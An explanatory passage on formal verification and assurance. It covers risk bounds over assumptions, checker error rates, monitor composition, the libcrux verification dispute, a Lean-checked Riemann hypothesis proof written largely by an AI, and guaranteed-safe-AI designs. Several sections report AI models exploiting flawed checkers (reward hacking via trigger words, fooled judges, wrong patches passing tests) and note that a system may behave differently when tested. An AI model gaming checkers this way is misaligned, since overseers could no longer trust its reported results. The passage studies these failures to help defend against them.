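People can also examine a suspicious proof after the kernels have accepted it. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* describes a bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether this will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. The $256 stake goes to charity.

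Both expect more kernel bugs and more models that exploit them. Max thinks that training will produce cheats subtle enough to get past reviewers. Thomas worries about tricks hidden in very large proofs, but thinks that they tend to be brittle. For instance, the faulty definition in the Collatz file causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source code and recompiles it, and a program could run that test on every definition in a proof. Reviewers and Claude both found the Collatz trick quickly, but nobody had tried to hide it. Kumar published it partly to draw attention to his company, which uses a verified proof checker that he helped to write.

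## Estimating the risk that the assumptions leave

Tests, monitors and extra kernels make a false assumption less likely but rarely rule one out. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know how much risk remains across all the assumptions.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the braking car's guarantee depends on three assumptions, and engineers have estimated how often each one fails. On 1% of trips the sensor overstates the gap by more than its margin. On 0.5% the brakes are weaker than the proof requires, and on 0.1% the interface code corrupts a reading. If the proof is right, the car can hit the obstacle only when at least one assumption is false, so the chance of a collision is at most

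1% + 0.5% + 0.1% = 1.6%.

Adams and Levine give the general theorem that the uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion (the probability that it is false) can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The theorem holds whether or not the premises fail independently.

The sum can be too high because it counts a trip twice if two assumptions fail on it. If the failures are independent, at least one assumption fails on 1.594% of trips, which is hardly different from the sum. But for ten assumptions that each fail on 10% of trips, the sum is 100%, which is useless as an upper bound. The true figure would be 65% if they failed independently, and 10% if they all failed on the same trips, such as those made in storms. The sum is also too high if the system often survives a false assumption, as a car with weak brakes does when it never has to brake hard.

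*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a method for arguing that a system is safe, describes the sum as sound but often highly conservative. Where every reasoning step is deductive, it multiplies the confidences instead, but this can be slightly too optimistic. If one camera fails in bright light on 10% of trips and another fails in the dark on a different 10%, both work on 80% of trips, but the product is 81%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends the sum for conservative estimates in small arguments with high confidence in every part.

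It also warns that probabilities are a poor way to check the logic of an argument. Suppose the proof treats the obstacle as fixed, nobody listed this as an assumption, and on 5% of trips the obstacle is moving towards the car. The bound should be 6.6%, but nobody could tell this from the three original estimates. The number of collisions might reveal the error. At a rate of 1.6%, 100 trips would produce 1.6 collisions on average, so 8 would be strong evidence of a bad estimate or a missing assumption. For a claimed risk of one in a million, the same check would take millions of trips.

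### Per reading and per trip

Suppose the sensor's error bound holds in 99.9% of readings. The car uses two readings a second, or 7,200 an hour, so on average 7.2 readings an hour violate the bound.

A guarantee per reading is therefore very different from a guarantee per trip. If the errors are independent, the chance of an hour without a violation is 0.999⁷²⁰⁰, or about 0.07%. To use the sum bound to promise that at most 1% of hour-long trips contain a violation, engineers must show that each reading fails with probability at most 0.01/7,200, or 1 in 720,000. They could also test whole trips. If 299 hour-long trips in a row contain no violation, they can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such trips have none. This test requires the trips to be independent of each other, but not the readings within a trip.

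Correlated errors leave the average of 7.2 an hour unchanged but change how the errors are spread. Suppose they occur only when dirt covers the lens, which happens once in 100 hours and spoils 720 readings in a row. About 99% of hours then contain no violation, but in the rest the sensor is wrong for six minutes at a stretch. If the car can recover from one or two bad readings but not from three in a row, independent errors would exceed that limit about once in 139,000 hours, while the dirty lens would do so once in 100 hours.

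The average also depends on where the car drives. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and the sensor violates its bound 0.72 times an hour in dry weather and 65.5 times an hour in rain. The overall average is 7.2 violations an hour. In a city where it rains 30% of the time, the same car would average about 20. Herd and colleagues' CUBICS method adjusts for this by weighting each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs.

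### How many accepted proposals are bad

A checker's error rate can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose a checker accepts every good proposal and wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 bad ones. The table shows what happens to a million proposals.

| Share of proposals that are good | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Bad share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

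If g is the share of good proposals and f the rate at which the checker accepts bad ones, the bad share of accepted proposals is

(1 − g)f / (g + (1 − g)f).

Both rows use the same checker, but good proposals are rarer on harder problems, so an acceptance is weaker evidence that the proposal is correct. If a problem has no solution, every acceptance is an error. A loop limited to 20 attempts at such a problem has a 0.2% chance of returning a bad answer, and one limited to 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance.

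In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on short programming tasks. They used a benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. With some models, this happened so often that even unlimited attempts couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

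Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. The best limit was then often fewer than 10 attempts, even if attempts cost nothing, because the tasks left unsolved after a few attempts tend to be the hard ones. For some weak models, the best limit was zero. They exempt proof checkers from this limit because, they argue, proof checkers never accept a wrong proof. The false Collatz disproof is an exception, but for honest attempts f is probably close enough to zero for the exemption to hold.

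Running the same checker again helps little, since it is likely to make the same mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) allows for this correlation when dividing a computing budget between proposals and checks. Different checkers can also share errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading language models acting as judges were together worth only about two independent votes.

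### What search does to the error rate

The value of f is an average over the bad proposals that someone tested, so it can change when the proposals change. Suppose the checker's only gap is that it accepts any program containing a certain odd command, and 1 in 10,000 bad proposals contain that command. A model that earns a reward for each accepted program will learn to use it. Once 1% of bad proposals contain the command, f has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, even though the checker is the same. If 1 in 100 proposals is good, about half of the accepted proposals are then bad.

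In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model ended up solving 0.6% of the tasks, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Random errors did much less damage in another study, where reversing the checker's verdicts on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that whether the proposer can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

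Prompting can have a similar effect without any training. In a study of software repair tasks, patches known to be wrong passed the tests on 18.4% of tasks when an attacker had one attempt, and on 28.5% when the attacker could keep revising.

The acceptance rate can't show that the proposer is exploiting the checker's errors, because it rises as the proposer learns to do so. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward from a faulty checker went up while the correctness of its answers went down. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the checker's errors on the proposer's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. This requires a way to judge at least a sample of those outputs more reliably than the checker does.

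Auditing a checker before training can also help. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Gandhudi (2026) weakened an exact checker in seven ways, trained models against each version, and scored every output with the exact checker. An audit of the weakened checker and a short trial run together predicted the kind of failure training would produce.

Closing known gaps is worthwhile but doesn't show that none are left. One group retrained a judge on the phrases that had fooled it, which cut its average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42. A new search then found phrases that fooled the improved judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time. If the proposer searches, a small f can only be safely assumed from an argument that covers every proposal, such as a soundness proof, and that argument has its own assumptions.

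### A guarantee inside a guarantee

Estimates of how often a component fails also come from data, which may have been collected somewhere other than where the system will operate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for systems that estimate their position from camera images or other sensor data. The method keeps three kinds of uncertainty separate instead of adding them up.

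1. Divide the possible positions and speeds into small tiles. In each tile, collect estimates from the perception system and calculate a range for the probability of each possible estimate. The ranges should contain the true probabilities with a confidence of 1 − α.
2. Have a model checker find the lowest probability of success that any values within those ranges allow. This is 1 − β.
3. Collect new estimates in the environment where the system will operate. From these, calculate the probability that the true values there also lie within the ranges. This is 1 − γ.

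With probability at least 1 − γ, the system succeeds in at least a fraction 1 − β of its runs in the new environment. For the original environment, the same success rate holds with probability at least 1 − α.

If β is 1% and γ is 30%, the sum bound gives a risk of failure of at most 31%. The nested form shows that nearly all of this comes from doubt about whether the model fits the new environment, so a better controller would hardly reduce it. A smaller α widens the ranges, which makes the new environment more likely to fit them but also makes the worst case within them worse.

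The first case study is a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting two barriers. It knows its own position but has only noisy estimates of the target's. With α at 5%, the method guaranteed success in at least 69% of runs from the farthest starting point. In tests in the unchanged environment, the agent succeeded every time. Peper and colleagues shifted the estimates to one side in ten further environments, and the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%. In all ten, 1 − γ was 0, compared with between 65% and 78% in four sets of data from the unchanged environment. The separation is clear, but the researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't tell whether those environments should count as different.

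In the second case study, a car with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill, and a neural network estimates its position from noisy images. The method guaranteed a success rate of 99.91% from two starting states. In both, the car is already close to the top and moving at or near its maximum speed, so the result provides little evidence about the difficult part of the climb.

The guarantees can be very loose. In a separate comparison, halving the width of the tiles raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98% without any change to the agent. But smaller tiles require larger models, and Peper and colleagues name poor scaling as the main limitation.

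A more serious problem with γ is that the theorem requires the new environment to fit the ranges in every tile, but the reported figure is the median over the tiles, chosen because tiles with little data gave very low values. The median works well as a warning sign, but a median of 70% means that half the tiles have a probability of 70% or less, so the chance that the environment fits all of them could be far lower. α has a similar problem. The algorithm divides it among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the agent's 576 tiles, so the chance that at least one range is wrong could be well above 5%.

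### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Vin and colleagues apply the sum bound to contracts in their tool ScenicProver. Each contract gets a lower bound on the probability that it holds, along with a confidence in that bound. A checked proof gives a probability of 1. Simulated tests give a bound calculated from the number of failures. The user enters the figures for an assumption. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

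For the emergency brake, tests supported the perception contract with a probability of 92.55%, and the user assigned a probability of 99% to the assumption that the brakes work as stated. The control system had a proof, and the speedometer's accuracy was an assumption treated as certain. The sum bound for the whole car is therefore 92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%. ScenicProver instead multiplies two confidences of 99.9% to get 99.8%, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. The sum bound gives almost the same result here without requiring independence.

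The tool can give a better bound by testing only the scenes that a proof doesn't cover. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. The perception system uses the median of its three sensors, so two accurate ones are enough. A proof therefore covers the 35% of simulated scenes where both conditions hold. Vin and colleagues could then spend all 8 hours testing the other 65%, which raised the result for the whole car to 94.59%. With this method, 15 minutes of testing gave a better bound than 8 hours without it.

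The other case study is of a drone that flies along a wall in wind. Without the split, all 1,752 test flights run in 8 hours succeeded. If the true success rate were 99.61%, the chance of that many successes in a row would be 0.9961¹⁷⁵², or about 0.1%, so 99.61% is the lower bound at 99.9% confidence. With the split, a proof covered 53% of the scenes. The same 8 hours then accounted for 3,718 scenes, 1,738 of them by simulation, and the bound rose to 99.81%.

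These gains depend on treating the manufacturers' guarantees as certain. The brake's improvement of 3.04 percentage points would disappear if the perception system failed in about 8.7% of the scenes that the proof covers. The drone's improvement is only 0.2 points, so a failure rate of about 0.4% in the covered scenes would cancel it. To keep that gain, the sensors and the assumption about how the drone responds to commands would have to be much more reliable. Even in simulation, a bound of 94.59% allows the car to get too close in about 1 run in 18.

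### Confidence from several monitors

All these figures are averages over many runs, but a car on the road has to check whether its assumptions hold now. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption a monitor that continuously estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and then combines the estimates.

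Suppose one monitor reports a 90% probability that its assumption holds, and another reports 80%. The sum bound gives a probability of at least 70% that both assumptions hold. Multiplying gives 72%, which is exact if the assumptions are independent and both monitors are accurate. Squaring the product gives a more cautious 52%. A weighted average with equal weights gives 85%, which can't be right because the probability that both hold can't exceed 80%. Logistic regression and Bayesian estimation use past data to determine how to combine the reports.

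Ruchkin and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated car climbing a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. In each case, one monitor checked whether the system was in a state that the proof covers, and the other checked whether it moved as the model predicts. The hill could be steeper than the proof assumed, and the underwater vehicle's fin could get stuck. The table shows how often each method gave a randomly chosen safe moment a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one (guessing would give 50%).

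| Method | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 70% | 80% |
| Model monitor alone | 67% | 66% |
| Weighted average | 74% | 81% |
| Product | 78% | 82% |
| Logistic regression | 76% | 83% |
| Bayesian estimate | 76% | 92% |

Every combination performed better than either of its monitors alone. Whether the assumptions held was also a good predictor of failure. When they didn't hold, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the vehicle stayed safe in 6%, so these exceptions would not make the sum bound much too high here.

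A method can rank moments well and still report the wrong probabilities. After sorting the scores into ten bands, Ruchkin and colleagues found that the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in its worst band, for both the car and the vehicle. For the car, the Bayesian estimate was 57 points too high in its worst band. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence for the vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. Tuning the car's monitors to be more cautious didn't help much, because the model monitor became less cautious when it was already more than 90% confident. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined score as an early warning, not as the final decision about safety.

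They also proved limits on the error of the product. If the two monitors' reported probabilities are wrong by at most e₁ and e₂, and the reports have variances v₁ and v₂, the average error of the product is at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

√(v₁v₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

With errors of at most 0.05 and variances of 0.04, this limit is about 0.14. It holds only under conditions on how the assumptions and monitors depend on each other, and these are hard to confirm in practice. It also holds only for two monitors. Extending it to three or more is an open problem, so for the three assumptions of the braking car the sum bound is the safer choice, provided each monitor's own figure isn't too high.

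## Writing and judging a claim that a system is verified

Most people who read that a system is verified cannot repeat the verification, so they have to judge the claim from what the developers wrote. Research papers, at least, often leave out the assumptions that a reader would most want to check.

### What published guarantees leave out

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers about software-controlled physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024, and found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption with one or more subjects, using 637 labels in all. Modelling assumptions, such as the assumption that certain equations describe how a car moves, made up 53.8% of the labels. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%, or about 54 labels across the 104 papers.

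Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Assumptions about perception were proportionally less common behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees of performance or of feasibility (that a valid plan exists), even though a car can't avoid an obstacle it hasn't detected. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare behind every kind of guarantee, although many of the systems contained networks. The few explicit assumptions mostly described properties from training, such as a Lipschitz bound. Most papers treated the network as another smooth function in the model.

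The survey's method may explain some of this. People assigned the labels by hand, and the broad label "system abstraction", which made up 35.5%, may include assumptions that belonged under sensing or networks. Li and colleagues also think their search favoured papers on modelling and verification, and that page limits may explain some omissions. The survey therefore doesn't show that engineers ignore the sensors in the systems they build, but someone who has only the paper about a system often can't find out how good its sensors have to be.

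Li and colleagues give four guidelines for closing these gaps. The first is to state whether a guarantee depends on the system's starting state. If it does, authors should describe the set of permitted starting states, give its size, and test how the result changes with it. For example, the proof for the braking car requires the car to start far enough from the obstacle to stop in time.

Under the guideline on sensing and perception, authors should state limits on noise, delay and missing readings, and the lowest acceptable rate of detecting the objects that matter for safety. They should then loosen these limits and report the effect on the guarantee. The survey praises a paper by Yang and Ozay for assuming that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. With m = 10 and k = 2, a monitor can check this assumption from the log of readings, which it could not do for an assumption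 such as "the sensor is reliable".

For neural networks, Li and colleagues ask authors to report the limits of the conditions the network can handle and a few numbers, such as a Lipschitz bound or the calibration error (how far the network's confidence is from its accuracy). They also want benchmarks with versions that differ only in the network, so that readers can see whether a guarantee depends on it.

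The last guideline concerns uncertainty. Li and colleagues recommend a nested form like that of Peper and colleagues, with one probability for the data collection and another for the trips:

P_data( P_trip(guarantee holds) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here α is the accepted risk on a trip, and δ is the risk that the collected data were misleading. A claim of "99% confidence" could mean that either α or δ is 1%. If it means δ, the car may still fail on a large share of trips.

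### A form for a claim

These guidelines are for research papers on physical systems. A claim about a product also needs a version number, a trusted base and a rule for changes, because developers keep changing a product after proving something about it. The form below has seven entries and is filled in for the braking car with its 4 m sensor margin.

| Entry | Braking car |
|---|---|
| Exact property | The car never touches the obstacle |
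| Version and components covered | The monitor's braking rule, by version number. The learned controller and the camera network have no proof |
| Permitted inputs and starting states | One fixed obstacle, and a starting gap of at least v²/12 metres at v metres per second |
| Assumptions, with the evidence for each | Brakes achieve 6 m/s² (track tests, dry road only). Sensor overstates the gap by at most 4 m (test drives). Speedometer is exact (no evidence yet) |
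| Trusted base | Compiler, processor, and the code that delivers readings and commands |
| What happens on rejection | Full braking |
| What change requires a new proof | A longer control period, stronger acceleration, or obstacles that move |

The entry "No evidence yet" is useful because a reader who sees it can ask for a test of the speedometer, where even a small error can use up the sensor margin. If the developers had left the speedometer out, only someone who knew the proof well would have noticed.

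The last entry prevents mistakes and also saves work. A new camera requires new test drives, but if it also overstates the gap by at most 4 m, the old proof still applies. Doubling the control period to one second changes the rule itself. A car travelling at 20 m/s then needs a true gap of 61.3 m before it may accelerate, up from 47 m.

Any entry that is only updated by hand deserves suspicion, because an entry that was correct on the day of the proof may no longer match the software a year later.

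### The libcrux dispute

libcrux is a library of cryptographic code in the programming language Rust, from a company called Cryspen. It includes ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer shouldn't be able to work out, and ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures. Cryspen's developers use a tool called hax to translate the Rust code into F*, where they prove that it can't crash and that it computes what the standard requires.

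The argument over libcrux lasted several months in 2026, and the number of known faults grew during that time, so each statement needs a date.

- On 5 February, Nadim Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. Someone else had reported a sixth in November 2025.
- On 12 February, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen replied.
- Symbolic Software answered with two faults in a specification and one in a proof.
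- By the last revision on 25 June, Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counted 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in formally verified specifications or proofs.

#### The developers' reply

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that libcrux's proofs cover many core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA but not the whole library, and that users also have to trust the Rust compiler, hax, F* and the system libraries. He doesn't claim that libcrux is free of bugs. The proofs don't rule out attacks that infer a secret from the compiled program's running time. He describes the library as young, with version numbers still below 0.1, and asks people to talk to Cryspen before using it.

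He also gives figures for HACL*, an older library he worked on that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from verified F* code, and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. They found errors in the specifications twice in nine years. Bugs in the unverified C were more common, although it makes up just over 1% of the total. Like Fonseca and colleagues' study of three verified distributed systems, these figures suggest that proofs keep bugs out of the code they cover.

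Bhargavan wrote of libcrux itself: "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code." He named two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and took the blame for the one in code his own test machines never ran. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* ("CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen) objects that he left out the other four bugs.

Three of those four belong under entries in the form that Bhargavan's post leaves empty. Two concern permitted inputs. The library hpke-rs numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, or 50 days at 1,000 messages a second, the counter returns to zero and the library encrypts with numbers it has already used, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. hpke-rs also failed to reject certain public keys that force the shared secret to be zero, so an attacker could predict the keys derived from it. The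 third concerns rejection. One malformed message made the receiving program crash because somebody had commented out the correct error handling. All three were in code without proofs, so they don't contradict Bhargavan's sentence, but they matter more to users than most of what the proofs cover.

#### A wrong specification beside correct code

The faults in Symbolic Software's answer are of a different kind, and anyone can check the arithmetic of the first. To save space, ML-KEM squeezes numbers from 0 to 3,328 into d bits, and later expands each stored value y back to roughly its old size. The standard defines the expanded value as 3329y/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can compute this by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the fraction:

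⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

Cryspen's formal specification of decompression added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Somebody had apparently copied the number from compression, where the divisor is 3,329 and 1,664 is correct. With d = 1 and y = 1, the standard gives 3,330/2 = 1,665, but the specification gives 4,993/2, which rounds down to 2,496. With y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

Symbolic Software slightly overstates this by writing that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. They disagree on every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10. When d is 11, the wrong formula adds 1,664 where the right one adds 1,024, but dividing by 2,048 gives the same result for 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

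The Rust code used the right formula, so users got correct results. But the specification was wrong, so no proof could have shown that the code matched it. The mistake had survived since August 2024 because the build accepted the module containing the unfinished proof without checking it. The first attempt to complete the proofs would probably have failed and exposed the error, although Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct by the wrong definition.

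The second fault was in the formal annotation specifying encryption, which omitted a step that the Rust code performed and an English comment beside the code described correctly. The third was in a proof, where a lemma (an intermediate theorem) stated that a function reading 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, returns only numbers that fit in a single bit. The developers had written correct versions of the lemma for 4-bit and 10-bit numbers in the same file.

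F* would have rejected that lemma if it had checked it. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's table listed the file as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* skips the proofs, and the build put it among the slow modules that it accepts unchecked by default. Symbolic Software found no setting in the project that turned on the full check. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification of all the code before it enters the library. His statement and Symbolic Software's finding could both be true if the automatic check ran each time but reported success without checking the slow modules.

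Whether these count as bugs in "the verified code" depends on what the phrase means. None of the three made the library compute a wrong result, so Bhargavan's sentence may hold for the code that runs. The table was still wrong, and a careful user would have relied on that part of the claim. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, since Cryspen develops verified cryptography and Symbolic Software offers audits, but a reader can check the point about the formula with a calculator.

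The practical remedy is to have the build generate a list of the verified components and everything it accepted without proof, much as Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. He reports that the projects differ considerably in managing these failures, specifically in whether they systematically document the limits of their proofs, run the proofs automatically, and tell users clearly what the proofs cover. These practices require no new proofs.

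#### The translator

For libcrux, the trusted base also includes hax, because the proofs are about the F* version of the code that hax produces. A second paper by Kobeissi, *Verification Facade* (2026), presents five examples built to show Rust code that passed its tests and went through hax without a warning, but had a security gap that the F* version hid or couldn't express.

Claims about AI-written proofs should also list faithful translation as an assumption. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used hax or a similar tool to translate cryptographic Rust code into Lean, and had two AI systems write the proofs. They point out that the AI systems can't compromise soundness because Lean's kernel checks every proof. That is right for the Lean version of the program, but the guarantee extends to the Rust program that people run only if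 the translation is faithful, which the kernel can't check.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical theorem leaves several entries of the form almost empty because it has no sensors, weather or later versions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 still severely tests the other entries. An AI model wrote much of the proof, and it runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

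#### The sentence to read

What a person has to read is much shorter. In ordinary notation, the theorem is:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, before Alpöge and Claude began, so the proposer had no say in it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how it got there. Its only difficult part is the zeta function ζ. When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum

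1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Elsewhere the sum has no finite value, and mathematicians extend the function to the rest of the complex plane. Mathlib does this indirectly, and its theory of the series, Fourier analysis and related functions takes about 7,500 lines. A reader can confirm that ζ is the right function without reading them all, by looking for theorems showing that ζ agrees with the sum where the sum exists and is complex differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. Mathlib also contains a proof that ζ(2) = π²/6, a famous value that a mistaken definition would probably not give.

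The function ζ has no value at s = 1, but functions in Lean are easier to use if they have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value to ζ(1). An arbitrary value like this can change what a theorem says, but here the condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point. Without that condition, a value of zero would add a zero off the critical line and make the statement false, and any other value would have no effect, so no choice of value could make the hypothesis easier to prove.

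The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anybody can define a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. It adds that Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's own version against the mathematics. If a theorem isn't in Mathlib, an expert needs to check its formal statement in the same way.

#### What the checkers did

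On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they checked that Mathlib's formulation is the right one, the code compiles, the theorem matches the formulation, and the proof is valid.

*Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) gives five reasons to doubt a computer-checked proof. Other people may be unable to reproduce it. The formal statement may be the wrong one. Added axioms may contradict each other. The proof assistant may accept an invalid step, or it may display a different formula from the one it proved.

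Dozens of people recompiled the library without errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of further checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the proof file, which is more than 61.5 billion bytes long, byte for byte.

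Checkers compared the statement of Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's, using two independent tools, and found the two identical. Such tools can compare the stored formulas, so a misleading display does not affect the result. The five main theorems in the library use only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the hypothesis, or anything equivalent, as an assumption.

A kernel could still have accepted an invalid step. After that year's kernel bugs, this was a reasonable worry about a proof by an AI model. The project could also have contained malicious code, a danger that cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) had already pointed out, so the communities exported the proof to a file that can't run code. They checked it with Lean's official kernel and several others, including con-leche and con-ron. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann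 Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the statement and explains that con-ron, like con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof.

In Sutherland's tests, nanoda accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, though five passed only after he raised a limit on the number of steps. On 22 November, two further runs with the official kernel were still going, but that kernel had already accepted every module separately.

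#### What the claim still assumes

In his announcement, which thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces, Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "formalized the arguments without assumptions". For a mathematician this means that the proof uses no unproved conjectures, and it is true. The claim that the theorem is correct still has four conditions:

- Mathlib's definitions mean what mathematicians think they mean.
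- Lean's logic, with its three axioms, is free of contradictions.
- The kernels don't share a flaw that this proof happens to use.
- The export and comparison programs faithfully pass on the theorem and its proof.

A mistake in the export would affect every kernel that reads the exported file, but the official kernel doesn't depend on the export when it checks the modules one by one. A false proof would therefore have to pass that kernel too. Faulty hardware is hardly a concern, because many people have repeated the checks on their own machines. The evidence for these conditions is much stronger than the evidence for any assumption about brakes or cameras.

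It also compares well with the evidence for the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. After five years, the referees of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof were only "99% certain" of it, so he led a project to check it by computer, which took about 20 person-years and finished in 2014. Adams examined the result, whose main theorem stated that the conjecture holds if two other results do. One was a set of about 23,000 inequalities, proved in around 600 separate sessions that took 5,000 hours of computing. The other came from a different proof assistant. The claim that the conjecture was proved therefore also depended on the programs and people that put these pieces together. Alpöge's library depends directly only on Mathlib, and its theorem has no such condition.

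Claims tend to get stronger as people repeat them. ENTER.CO writes that nanoda also has a proof that it can't accept anything false, but the joint statement names only con-leche and con-ron. The library also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The entry for the exact property matters here because the hypothesis covers a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions and leaves out wider families for which people have made similar conjectures.

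The theorem won't need a new proof unless someone finds an error in the current one, but the checks may need repeating. If a developer discovers another kernel bug, anyone can run the exported proof through the repaired kernel, which takes less than an hour for nanoda. If Mathlib changes its definition of ζ, someone has to show that the old and new definitions agree.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. A form for a verification claim has no entry for whether anyone understands the proof, because none of the checks requires that.

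## Whether the method can cover harm from general AI systems

So far the specifications have covered narrow properties, such as a car not touching an obstacle or a decompressor returning the original file. Some researchers want to use the same proposer-checker arrangement for a much broader property, that a general AI system causes no serious harm.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

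*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as more computing is used.

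Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose for a town's water. A short program can check the system's output against the rule "never add more than 3 mg per litre". The rule "at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the water makes anyone ill" is about the effect on people, so to check it the verifier needs a world model of how dose, flow and temperature affect the water at the tap, and of how too much or too little chlorine affects health.

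The world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Engineers might manage this for a dosing program. But if the same system can also email residents and order chemicals, the model has to include what residents do after reading the emails.

They don't think testing alone can justify high confidence. ChatGPT went through months of testing, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

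The three parts can vary in strength, and Dalrymple and colleagues give each one a scale.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained black-box simulator (0–1) | Models of cause and effect, partly machine-made, which people can test (2) or experts fully audit (3) | A model proved to follow from physical laws (4), or a property that holds in every possible world (5) |
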